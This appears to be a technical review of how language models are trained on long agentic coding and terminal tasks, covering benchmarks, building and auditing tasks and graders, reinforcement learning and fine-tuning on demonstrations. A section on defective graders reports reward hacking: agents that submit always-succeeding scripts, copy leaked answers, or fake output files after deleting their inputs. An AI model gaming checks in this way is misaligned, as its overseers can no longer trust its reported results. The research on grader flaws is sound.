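# Training Language Models on Long Agentic Tasks, and How Their Accuracy Responds

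## What agentic tasks are and how models came to be trained on them

A language model acts as an agent when it works through a task in a loop, issuing a command or tool call, reading the result, and using it to choose the next action. The standard example is fixing a bug in a large codebase. Until about 2024, developers mostly got models to do this by prompting, which means putting instructions and worked examples in the model's input without changing the model. Since then they have increasingly trained models on the tasks. They started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example attempts, usually successful ones. They then moved to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the actions in the better-scored attempts more likely. Most of the published evidence comes from software, where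 tests can score the attempts.

### One bug fix, turn by turn

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example written to show a model how the work goes. The agent has to fix a script that should print the first ten prime numbers but doesn't. It creates an empty file, then pastes the script into it. On its third turn it runs the script and gets 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13. The code that looks for divisors stops just before the square root, so it never divides 4 by 2 or 9 by 3. The agent rewrites that line, reruns the script, gets ten primes, and submits.

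That took six turns. A turn is one message from the model, any action the model takes with it, and the environment's response. The full record of the attempt, from instruction to last action, is its trajectory. A trajectory that a developer samples during training is a rollout. The environment is the sandbox in which the commands run, typically a container, which is an isolated copy of a file system with the right software already installed.

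The harness is the program that sets the model's tools, prompts and control loop. The harness here follows the design of *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). It offers ordinary shell commands, special commands for opening, searching and editing files, and a `submit` command that ends the attempt. It treats two commands in one message as an error. Other harnesses are quite different. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent provides only a shell, while Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together.

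Besides the toy prime-number script, Golubev and colleagues print a real training task from the Python library deepchem. A user had reported that after replacing part of a dataset with `set_shard`, the function `get_shape` still gave the old size, 10 rows instead of 9. The agent receives this report and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the grader, which is the tests or checks that decide whether the final state of the environment is correct. Here the grader is a new test that builds a ten-row dataset, drops a row and checks that the reported size is 9. The developers' fix added a single line, but an agent could write something different and still pass, because the test checks only how the code behaves at the end.

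Such a test is called a fail-to-pass test because it fails before the requested change and must pass after it. Graders usually add pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the change and must still pass after it, to catch damage to existing behaviour. The deepchem task includes none, so a patch that corrected the count but broke another part of the library would have passed.

The usual measure of an agent is pass@1, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Golubev and colleagues trained a model from 11% to 39% pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. After training, its pass@10 was 58.4%. The tasks varied widely in difficulty for the model, which solved some nearly every time and failed about four in ten on all ten attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, ten independent attempts at 39% would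 have solved about 99% of them.

### How this differs from answering a maths question

A model that answers a maths question reads the question, reasons at any length, and produces one answer, with no outside response until the end. Golubev and colleagues instead treat an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for acting step by step in an environment that is not fully visible. At step $t$ the environment has a true state, which includes every file and running process. The agent has only the history $h_t$, which starts as the task description and grows each turn by one command and its output. The model, with parameters $\theta$, picks the next command $a_t$ from a distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$.

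In practice, an agent's history covers only a small part of the environment's state. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks whose codebases average about 970 files and 340,000 lines, excluding tests. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. An agent therefore has to decide what to look at, and it can easily submit a fix without having opened the relevant file. The agent also changes the codebase as it works, so if it damages a file on turn 8, turn 9 starts from the damaged file.

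The reward also arrives late in this set-up, because every step except the last earns zero. The whole trajectory $\tau$ gets $R(\tau) = 1$ if the final patch passes the tests and $R(\tau) = 0$ if it fails. A failed forty-turn trajectory may contain thirty-nine sensible turns, and the zero reward doesn't identify the bad one.

### Why length matters

If each step of a task succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the whole attempt fail, a 100-step attempt succeeds with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Successful runs by GPT-4 in SWE-agent took a median of 12 steps, and an attempt of that length would succeed 89% of the time under the same assumptions. The trajectories that *daVinci-Agency* (2026) collected as training data for long tasks average 116 tool calls, and an attempt with that many steps would succeed 31% of the time. Cutting the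 failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1% would raise the success rate on 100-step tasks from 37% to 90%. On this simple model, small gains in reliability per step matter far more on long tasks than on short ones.

The model underestimates accuracy, though, because agents can notice and repair mistakes. The clearest numbers come from Yang and colleagues, whose harness rejects any edit that introduces a serious syntax error and tells the agent why. Just over half of GPT-4 Turbo's trajectories on SWE-bench included at least one rejected edit. Attempts to edit ended in an accepted edit 90.5% of the time, and 57.2% of the time after one rejection. If agents repaired mistakes of every kind at the 57.2% rate, a 1% error rate would leave an unrepaired mistake on about 0.43% of steps, and an agent would finish a hundred steps with none about 65% of the time. This rough calculation is probably too optimistic,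 because the harness reports a syntax error at once, whereas the agent gets no report of a misread requirement before the grader runs.

The same figures also count against independence because a failed edit made the next failure more likely. Yang and colleagues attributed 23.4% of the unsolved tasks they examined to runs of failed edits. Weaker models can get stuck. Pan and colleagues found that an open model with 32 billion parameters, before they trained it, repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training might therefore help on long tasks by making errors rarer or recovery more likely, but the 37% figure accounts only for making errors rarer.

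### From prompting to training

The loop in the prime-number example, a thought followed by an action and an observation, comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). They prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with one or two worked examples and let it continue in the same style. The prompted model beat agents that other researchers had trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand task instances, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These results gave researchers little obvious reason to train models on such tasks.

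*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's gains on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the task at hand, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could lower performance. Yao and colleagues had already found that ReAct prompting worked poorly on smaller models. On a question-answering benchmark, it was the worst of four prompting methods for the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, but it became the best of the four after fine-tuning on 3,000 correct trajectories.

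For a while the larger gains came from the harness. SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, consists of 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python repositories. Before SWE-agent, the best result on it was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved relevant files and wrote a patch in a single step. With the SWE-agent harness, Yang and colleagues reached 12.47% using GPT-4 Turbo, without changing the model. On a 300-task subset, the same model solved 18% in their harness and 11% with a plain shell. Its successful runs usually began by reproducing or locating the bug, as in the prime-number example, and then alternated between editing and rerunning the code. But this approach relied on a few proprietary models. The open models that Yang and colleagues tried did poorly as agents, partly because some could process too little text at once.

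Training needed tasks that a program could run and grade, and these were scarce. SWE-bench's own training split had the developers' patches but no working environments. SWE-Gym, released in December 2024, supplied 2,438 tasks with both patches and working environments. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks, kept 491 successful trajectories, and fine-tuned that same 32-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The model was trained to imitate stronger models, and the tests were used only to filter the examples.

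*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to software engineering without an agent. Its model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, received the issue and the full text of the relevant files in one prompt and wrote a patch. The reward measured how closely the patch matched the developers' own, so no code had to run, and the team could draw on a pool of about 11 million pull requests (proposed code changes on GitHub) without building sandboxes. The model scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified by generating 500 patches per problem and submitting the highest-ranked one, so its score is not comparable with that of an agent making a single attempt.

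Within months, models were being trained with RL on the full loop. Cao, Hegde and colleagues, in *SkyRL*, built a training pipeline for long tasks in environments that change as the agent acts. Most earlier tools had assumed short exchanges with no lasting state. They raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 18.0% to 21.6%, a modest gain, but from only around 300 training samples. In May 2025 OpenAI launched its Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent ran on a version of o3 trained with RL on real coding tasks, among other things to rerun tests until they pass. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the reward. That September OpenAI (2025) described GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 with training focused on real software engineering.

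An open counterpart, DeepSWE-Preview, followed in July. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how the company and its partner Agentica trained it from the open model Qwen3-32B with RL alone, using about 4,500 tasks and no demonstrations. Its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its technical report on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with RL and large-scale synthetic agentic data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds that the reports on Qwen3, LongCat, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 also describe relying on synthetic data, and criticizes these developers for neither releasing the data nor explaining in detail how they made it.

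In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (October 2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen call RL with automatically checkable rewards "now a standard stage in training coding agents". They work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data, so they have an interest in saying so, but others describe much the same practice. Dettmers (2026) introduces a coding agent that a team of five at the research institute Ai2 built on 32 GPUs, and contrasts it with the usual large RL systems, which use hundreds. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, has an RL stage for general agent work and then a separate one on about 4,000 terminal and repository tasks. The second stage added only about two points on SWE-bench Verified, to a model that already scored 65.6%. The largest developers publish much less than the open projects, so the details of their training are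 harder to establish.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how well this training works comes from six benchmarks. The entries for SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon follow Mehta and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What an agent has to do |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve 500 GitHub issues in Python repositories, a subset of SWE-bench that people checked by hand |
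| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolve harder issues that need changes to several files; 731 public tasks from 11 repositories |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete difficult command-line tasks, from system administration to scientific computing; version 2.1 has 89, version 3 has 74 harder ones, and version 4 revises version 3 |
| DeepSWE | Add 113 original features to 91 repositories in five languages; reference solutions average 668 added lines |
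| SWE-Marathon | Build 20 complete systems, with up to 10 hours for the agent and expert estimates of up to 400 hours |
| Toolathlon | Carry out long general tasks through tool calls, mostly outside programming |

The DeepSWE benchmark is from 2026 and is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview, a model from 2025. Most of the results from 2025 are on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure.

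## Building the training tasks and their graders

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that the graders for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. On a benchmark, a fault like this makes models look worse than they are, and in training it gives correct solutions a reward of zero, so the model learns to avoid them. Training collections contain thousands of tasks, too many for most teams to check by hand, so their builders rely on automatic checks that catch only some faults.

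### What a task consists of

A task combines an instruction, a sandbox and a grader. Developers keep the grader hidden, as in the deepchem example, because an agent that could read the tests could write code that passes them and does nothing else. Developers also define which actions are valid and what the agent sees after each one. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives a small example in which the agent plays the word game Wordle. The agent submits a five-letter guess and learns which letters are correct, misplaced or absent, but never sees the target word.

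The wording of an instruction can greatly change a task's difficulty. The same post describes Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment built by the company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks gave explicit calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

### Where the tasks come from

Software repositories contain many reported issues that developers have fixed and written tests for, and any of these can become a task like the deepchem one. Pan and colleagues built the SWE-Gym tasks this way from 11 Python repositories. They also released 64,689 issues from 358 repositories, but without working environments for them. Setting up those environments is the hard part, since old code needs old versions of other software.

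*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write installation recipes from files such as the README and revise them when errors came back. It started from about 450,000 pull requests, narrowed them to 153,400 candidates, and ended with 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. The recipes worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used an agent that installs the software interactively and debugs as it goes. It kept 32,079 of about 580,000 candidates, in 20 languages. It then reused the working installations for more than 120,000 further tasks, built from pull requests with no linked issue. A model wrote the instructions for these tasks.

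Mined tasks are real problems, and the developers' own fix proves that each has a solution. But people often write issues for colleagues who know the code, and developers write tests with one particular fix in mind. An agent can therefore misread the issue, or write working code that fails the tests.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of work by first getting one working installation per repository and then inserting many bugs. A model rewrote functions, a script deleted loops or changed operators, and a model undid past pull requests. The team kept a bug if it made at least one passing test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time. That sum covered issue descriptions for only about 10,000 of the bugs. At the reported 2.5 cents each, describing the rest would add roughly $1,000. Tasks from one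 repository share a container, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes, against 6 terabytes for SWE-Gym. *R2E-Gym* (2025) also builds tasks synthetically, and the subset in Yang and colleagues' comparison has about 4,600 tasks from 10 repositories.

Inserted bugs may not resemble the ones developers make. Yang and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to each kind of bug. It scored 9.2% on SWE-bench Verified after training with bugs made by undoing pull requests, 8.6% with bugs made by scripts, and 5.7% with bugs that a model inserted on request. The first two results are within each other's margin of error, so realism seems to have mattered less than one might expect. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model trained on real fixes in reverse to turn correct code into buggy code. Evaluators rated its bugs as more likely to occur in real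 development in 55.9% of cases, and those of a second variant in 61.2%.

There is less public history of command-line work to build tasks from, so several teams have had a model write whole tasks. For *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) sampled a category, a complexity level and a scenario for each task. A model turned these into an instruction and a private record of the correct end state, built a container, and wrote the tests. This produced 3,255 tasks. *SETA* (2026) describes more than 4,500 terminal environments made by converting existing material into tasks and then varying the tasks' difficulty.

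Ivison, Yin and colleagues built TMax, the largest of these three collections, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro (*Tmax*, 2026). They combined nine settings for each task, including the subject, programming language, kind of user making the request, number of commands needed and type of grader. This spread the tasks almost evenly across nine subjects, whereas the earlier terminal collections they examined had between 34% and 95% of their tasks in one subject. It also made the tasks harder. At the first attempt, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, solved 92% of a sample from Endless Terminals and 49% of a sample from TMax.

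Generating tasks gives developers control over subject and difficulty that no repository can. However, one model typically writes both the task and its grader, with no human solution to test them against, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. Ivison and colleagues also expect their method to work poorly for tasks in large codebases, which are hard to invent.

People can also write tasks, and experts can cover kinds of work that leave no public record, but the cost keeps collections small. The terminal benchmarks that Gandhi and colleagues surveyed had at most hundreds of tasks, and the expert-written sets that developers have used for training include one of about 1,700 coding tasks and one of 363 office tasks. Human-written graders can also be flawed. *Veritas* (2026) reports a test of the hand-written checks in the DeepSWE benchmark, in which researchers deleted one block of changes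 from each reference solution and ran the grader. The incomplete solution still got full marks in 36 of 106 tasks.

### Quality control, step by step

Builders first run the tests to check that they work. SWE-rebench ran each mined task's new tests before and after the developers' fix, and required at least one fail-to-pass test and no test that the fix broke. SWE-rebench V2 runs the project's full test suite, reruns each task three times, and drops any task whose results change between runs. The reruns catch badly unstable tests but often miss mildly unstable ones, since a test that fails at random one time in ten still gives the same result all three times 73% of the time. In compiled languages, the tests may run a program built from the old code, so the setup agent has to add a rebuild after each fix.

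A grader that works at release can still fail during training. The Agentic AI Foundation's post describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the rendering software timed out, the attempt received a reward of zero, the same as a bad painting, so the developer changed the system to discard those attempts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits across 147 environments every one to three days during training. Among other things, the auditors looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer could earn that score.

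The next check is whether the task can be solved. For a mined task, the developers' fix shows that it can, but a generated task has to be tried. Gandhi and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 16 attempts at each candidate and threw away the ones it never solved, which were about half. Such a filter also removes tasks that are sound but hard, especially when the model gets few attempts. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail all 16 attempts about 19% of the time, but it will fail both of two attempts 81% of the time. Automatic checks can also pass tasks that are impossible. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that 12.4% of the tasks on synthetic websites that an automatic checker had marked as feasible were impossible according to both a second checker and the researchers. Verifying and repairing the sites cut this to 2.3%.

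It is harder to check that the instruction specifies what the grader tests. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgements of SWE-bench tasks. It reached 79% accuracy on whether an issue was clear, but always giving the more common answer would have scored 80%, since 329 of the 413 validation examples had the same label. On whether the tests were fair, it reached 67%, against 56% for always giving the more common answer. They published the model's labels so that others could filter by them, but did not use them to drop tasks. SWE-rebench V2 instead keeps a mined task only if three separate models all rate the issue as clear enough. It also lists the names and signatures of the functions that the tests call, because an agent could not otherwise guess them.

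Running code gives firmer evidence of a faulty task than a model's opinion does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that, where practical, writes an alternative solution consistent with the instruction and runs the grader on it. If the grader rejects the solution, this proves the task has a fault. The Beam team rewrote unclear instructions and excluded tasks whose faults they could not fix. Human review remains an option for smaller collections. In *POSEIDON* (2026), three auditors with research experience independently reviewed each scientific task, and a senior auditor decided unresolved cases.

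Finally, the tasks must be the right difficulty for the model. Many RL algorithms judge each attempt against the other attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt earns the same reward teaches the model nothing. *Rufus-Air* drops tasks that the model already solves and, in most stages, those it never solves. But the right set of tasks changes as the model improves. By the end of Ivison and colleagues' training run on Endless Terminals, the 9-billion-parameter model solved so many tasks on every attempt that they had to generate seven times as many attempts as a batch needed. In *ARISE*, Feng, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore choose tasks during training. They estimate the model's pass rate $p$ on particular working habits within each type of task and weight the choice by $p(1-p)^2$, which is largest when the model passes one time in three.

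### The RIVER audit of TMax

Ivison and colleagues first built TMax without testing whether its tasks were solvable, because they expected training to skip any task that no attempt solved. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, then audited about 14,400 of its environments and called their method RIVER. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, grader and container setup, without running anything. It judged whether a competent agent who followed the instruction could understand the task and pass, and whether the grader tested the work. It then labeled the task as clean or as having one of seven defects, such as a weak grader, an instruction that contradicts the grader, a missing file or a leaked answer.

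Only 35.8% of the environments had no defects, and 40.4% had a grader weak enough to pass work that did not complete the task. In two other public collections, TermiGen and TerminalTraj, 10.1% and 3.3% of the environments had no defects.

GPT-5.4 can mislabel tasks, so Yao and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. Claude agreed that 94 of the 105 flagged environments were defective, but it agreed with only 6 of the 15 "clean" labels. The true share of clean tasks may well be lower than GPT-5.4's 35.8%. Ivison and colleagues later audited the original 14,601 tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which labeled only 7.7% clean and judged 76.4% of the graders too weak. The two audits cover nearly the same tasks, so most of the gap between 7.7% and 35.8% must come from how strict each judge was.

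Yao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 two attempts at each task that had passed the audit and removed the tasks it failed both times. That left about 3,500, under 30% of the original set. They trained Qwen models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on these tasks, using most of Ivison and colleagues' training setup, and compared the results with the scores Ivison and colleagues had reported for the full, unrepaired set. On average, the gains from RL with the smaller set were 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite, an easier 100-task benchmark related to Terminal-Bench, and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

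Those percentages apply to the points that training added, so they can be large when the original gain was small. The comparison is also between one team's runs and another team's published scores, with some differences in infrastructure. Yao and colleagues ran a more informative control on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score across four terminal benchmarks was 12.5 before RL, 17.7 after RL on 3,500 randomly chosen, unfiltered TMax tasks, and 19.4 with the full RIVER recipe. RL on unfiltered tasks thus produced about three quarters of the full recipe's gain. The full recipe also penalizes repeated commands, so filtering may not explain all of the remaining 1.7 points.

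### Reward hacking from defective graders

Reward hacking is earning reward without doing the task its author intended. Yao and colleagues found clear cases among agents trained on unfiltered TMax tasks. In one, the agent had to write a replacement for a program that compared software version numbers, and the grader checked that the two programs agreed. The original was broken and reported success on every input. The agent tried a few comparisons that should have failed, noticed the fault, and received full reward for submitting a script that always reports success.

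Graders can also reject correct answers. Another agent applied a formula exactly as instructed and got the correct answer, 0.664799, but the grader gave it no credit because its stored answer was 0.664815.

Weak graders are common, and capable models can find them without help. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), an audit of 1,968 terminal tasks found 323 that frontier models could exploit from the task description alone.

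How much this harms training depends on the kind of error. Suppose a grader errs at random, passing a correct solution with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A model that solves a fraction $q$ of its tasks then gets an average reward of $f + q(t - f)$. As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, solving more tasks earns more reward, so training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. By contrast, copying a leaked answer works every time. An agent that solves a task honestly on 30% of attempts gets more than three times as much reward by copying, so RL will favour copying. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites research on both kinds of error, including one study in which making half the training graders too lenient cut the model's real ability by 7 points.

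*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, however, found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems between training with leaky tests and training with sound ones. Its preregistered experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Short exercises give a model few ways to cheat, while an agent at a command line can search the file system for the answer, so the 7-point loss is probably the better guide for agentic tasks. Repairing the graders may not stop a model from cheating. Ivison and colleagues made a light check of their 9-billion-parameter model after training on repaired tasks and found two clear cases of cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the answer by hand. Both attempts scored zero. They do not report a similar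 check before training, so the training may not have caused the cheating.

### More tasks or cleaner ones

Gandhi and colleagues argue that simple RL works once there are enough environments. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) makes a similar case for variety, drawing tasks from 5,200 repositories and criticizing SWE-Gym for using 11. In the broadest test of these ideas, Ivison and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with the same recipe on 13 collections. The table shows a selection of these collections, with clean shares for those covered by the RIVER audit. The margins of error are about two points.

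| Training tasks | Number | Clean in the RIVER audit | Terminal-Bench-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | – | – | 49.4 | 20.5 |
| TerminalTraj | 5,138 | 3.3% | 52.5 | 15.9 |
| TermiGen | 3,556 | 10.1% | 54.7 | 21.2 |
| SWE-smith | 59,136 | not audited | 60.2 | 27.3 |
| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | not audited | 62.0 | 28.4 |
| TMax before repair | about 14,600 | 35.8% | 59.8 | 27.3 |
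| TMax after repair | 13,565 | not audited | 65.6 | 29.6 |

The number of tasks predicts very little here. SWE-smith has about 24 times as many tasks as Endless Terminals and did no better. Among the three audited collections, the cleaner ones produced better models, and training on the least clean one left the model worse on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than no RL. This is only suggestive, because the collections come from different teams and differ in many other ways. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they hold the collection nearly fixed. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite faulty graders and clean up leaked answers in 12,440 tasks, kept the 1,125 clean ones and dropped the rest. The repair added 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 2.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the 2.3-point gain is within the noise.

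An inexpensive set of tasks can also work well if the tasks are repaired. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B write, audit and repair 3,100 tasks, then trained the same model on them. It scored 62.0 and 27.3, about as well as it did after training on the much larger unrepaired set from Gemini 3 Pro.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly by training on fewer subject areas. On held-out TMax tasks, their 8-billion-parameter model solved 32.3% before RL, 53.9% after training on all eight areas, and 53.6% after training on four. After training on only about 800 tasks from two areas, debugging and systems work, it still solved 49.2%. But the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the test could not measure how much training on a narrow collection lowers accuracy on unfamiliar work.

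On this evidence, a team with a few thousand tasks would probably gain more from cleaning them than from generating more. The argument is weaker for strong models. Training on even the repaired TMax raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by only 0.3 points, and a filter that discards every task GPT-5.4 fails twice removes many of the hard tasks that such a model still has to learn from. Repairing faulty tasks instead of discarding them avoids part of this loss. However, Ivison and colleagues did not repeat their audit after the repairs, so it is unknown how many of the 12,440 tasks are now sound.

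## Training on demonstrations first

RL usually teaches a model nothing from tasks it always fails, and weak models face many such tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 1.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If it solved every training task at that rate and made eight attempts at each, it would fail all eight on 89% of the tasks. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of the work done well, until it succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce its successes.

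### Which parts of a trajectory the model learns

*MiroThinker* (2025), a report on an open research agent, gives the usual training objective. At turn $t$ the demonstration contains a thought $T_t$, an action $A_t$ and the environment's response. With $x$ for the instruction and $H_{<t}$ for everything that came before turn $t$, the loss for one trajectory is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(T_t, A_t \mid x, H_{<t}).$$

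Training lowers this loss by making each demonstrated thought and action more probable. Tool output appears only in the history $H_{<t}$, so the model reads it but does not learn to write it. In the prime-number example, the loss covers the command that runs the script and the later edit that fixes it, but not the ten numbers the script printed, which the environment supplies when the agent is at work. If the model also trained on tool output, much of its training would go toward predicting file listings and test logs, and it might learn to invent a result when it should run the command.

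A trajectory that passes the grader can still contain bad steps. Even in demonstrations from leading models, *MiroThinker* found repeated text and tool calls with wrong names or malformed arguments, which were filtered out or repaired. Plain SFT would make such calls more probable. Huawei's CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, describes another remedy, which is to mask the faulty step, keeping its tokens in the history but excluding them from the loss. The model can then still learn from the next turn, where the agent reads the error message and corrects itself. Deleting the step would also remove the error message that the agent is responding to.

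### Where the demonstrations come from

Most demonstrations come from a stronger model, called the teacher. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on tasks they had mined from GitHub and kept the trajectories whose patches passed all the tests. The teachers' success rates ranged from 3.6% to 20.2%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which supplied the most trajectories, succeeded on 16% of its attempts, so it needed about six attempts to produce each usable demonstration.

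In rejection fine-tuning, the model attempts the tasks itself and then trains on the attempts that passed, so no teacher is needed. Golubev and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy from 11% to 20% before RL. It takes little compute, and the demonstrations are in the model's style, but they can only come from tasks that the model sometimes solves.

The strongest agent does not necessarily produce the best training data. Raoof and colleagues had five models attempt the same mix of tasks, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks, but the copy trained on its trajectories scored only 21.7% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The copy trained on trajectories from GLM-4.7, an older open model, scored 28.0% and 8.6%.

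One possible reason is that a very capable agent finishes in fewer turns and so shows less of the process. Raoof and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that training on longer demonstrations gave better results. They compared trajectories of at least five turns with a random selection of the same number of tokens. Training on the longer trajectories gave 24.7% on the SWE-bench sample, against 19.3% for the random selection, and 10.9% against 7.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

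The kind of task mattered even more than the teacher. Across 95 ways of producing tasks, with 10,000 trajectories each, scores on the SWE-bench sample ranged from 0% to 32.3%. SWE-smith's inserted bugs gave the highest score on that sample but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Questions from Super User, a help site for computer users, gave 13.3% on the SWE-bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. A mix of the four best sources did reasonably well on both, with 29.3% on the SWE-bench sample and 8.2% on Terminal-Bench.

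### How accuracy rises with more demonstrations

In 2025, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 8,209 successful trajectories, which raised its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified from 6.4% to 38.0%. Accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of data they tried. The SWE-smith team had fine-tuned the same starting model to reach 40.2% in the SWE-agent harness, but their fine-tuned model scored only about 31% when Zeng and colleagues ran it in the OpenHands harness. A model evidently learns some skills from demonstrations that are specific to one harness.

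Raoof and colleagues extended the curve to 100,000 trajectories. Their results for Qwen3-8B are below.

| Demonstrations | SWE-bench Verified, 100-task sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 24.3% | 7.9% |
| 31,600 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 39.7% | 10.9% |

Accuracy did not rise evenly with more data. Tripling the data from 10,000 trajectories added almost nothing, and tripling it again added 13 points on the SWE-bench sample. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the last gain there was about three tasks. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 100,000 trajectories raised its score from 29.1% to 54.0% on the full SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Another model, trained from the same base on 264,000 terminal trajectories, scored 41.9% and 25.1%, respectively.

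The benefit of extra trajectories depends heavily on what they contain. Accuracy stopped improving when Raoof and colleagues went from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by collecting more attempts at the same tasks. It kept rising when they instead had a model reword the instructions of their smallest source, turning 997 problems into more than 21,000 versions. This added no new problems, so the gain came from more varied wording. But using 16 sources instead of four lowered scores on all three of their benchmarks, probably because the additional sources were worse.

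### Fewer, better-filtered demonstrations

The CodeArts team took the opposite approach, with a filter called STITCH. It first drops trajectories that a simple statistical model predicts are unlikely to be successes, based on features such as the number of tool calls and the share that succeeded. A language model then reads the rest in segments that never separate an action from its result, carrying a summary from each segment to the next. The model scores each segment from 1 to 10, and only high-scoring segments count towards the loss, so STITCH can use the good parts of a poor trajectory.

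With 752 Python trajectories selected in this way, the CodeArts team improved models of very different sizes on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Before | Plain rejection fine-tuning | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 230 billion | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7, 355 billion | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

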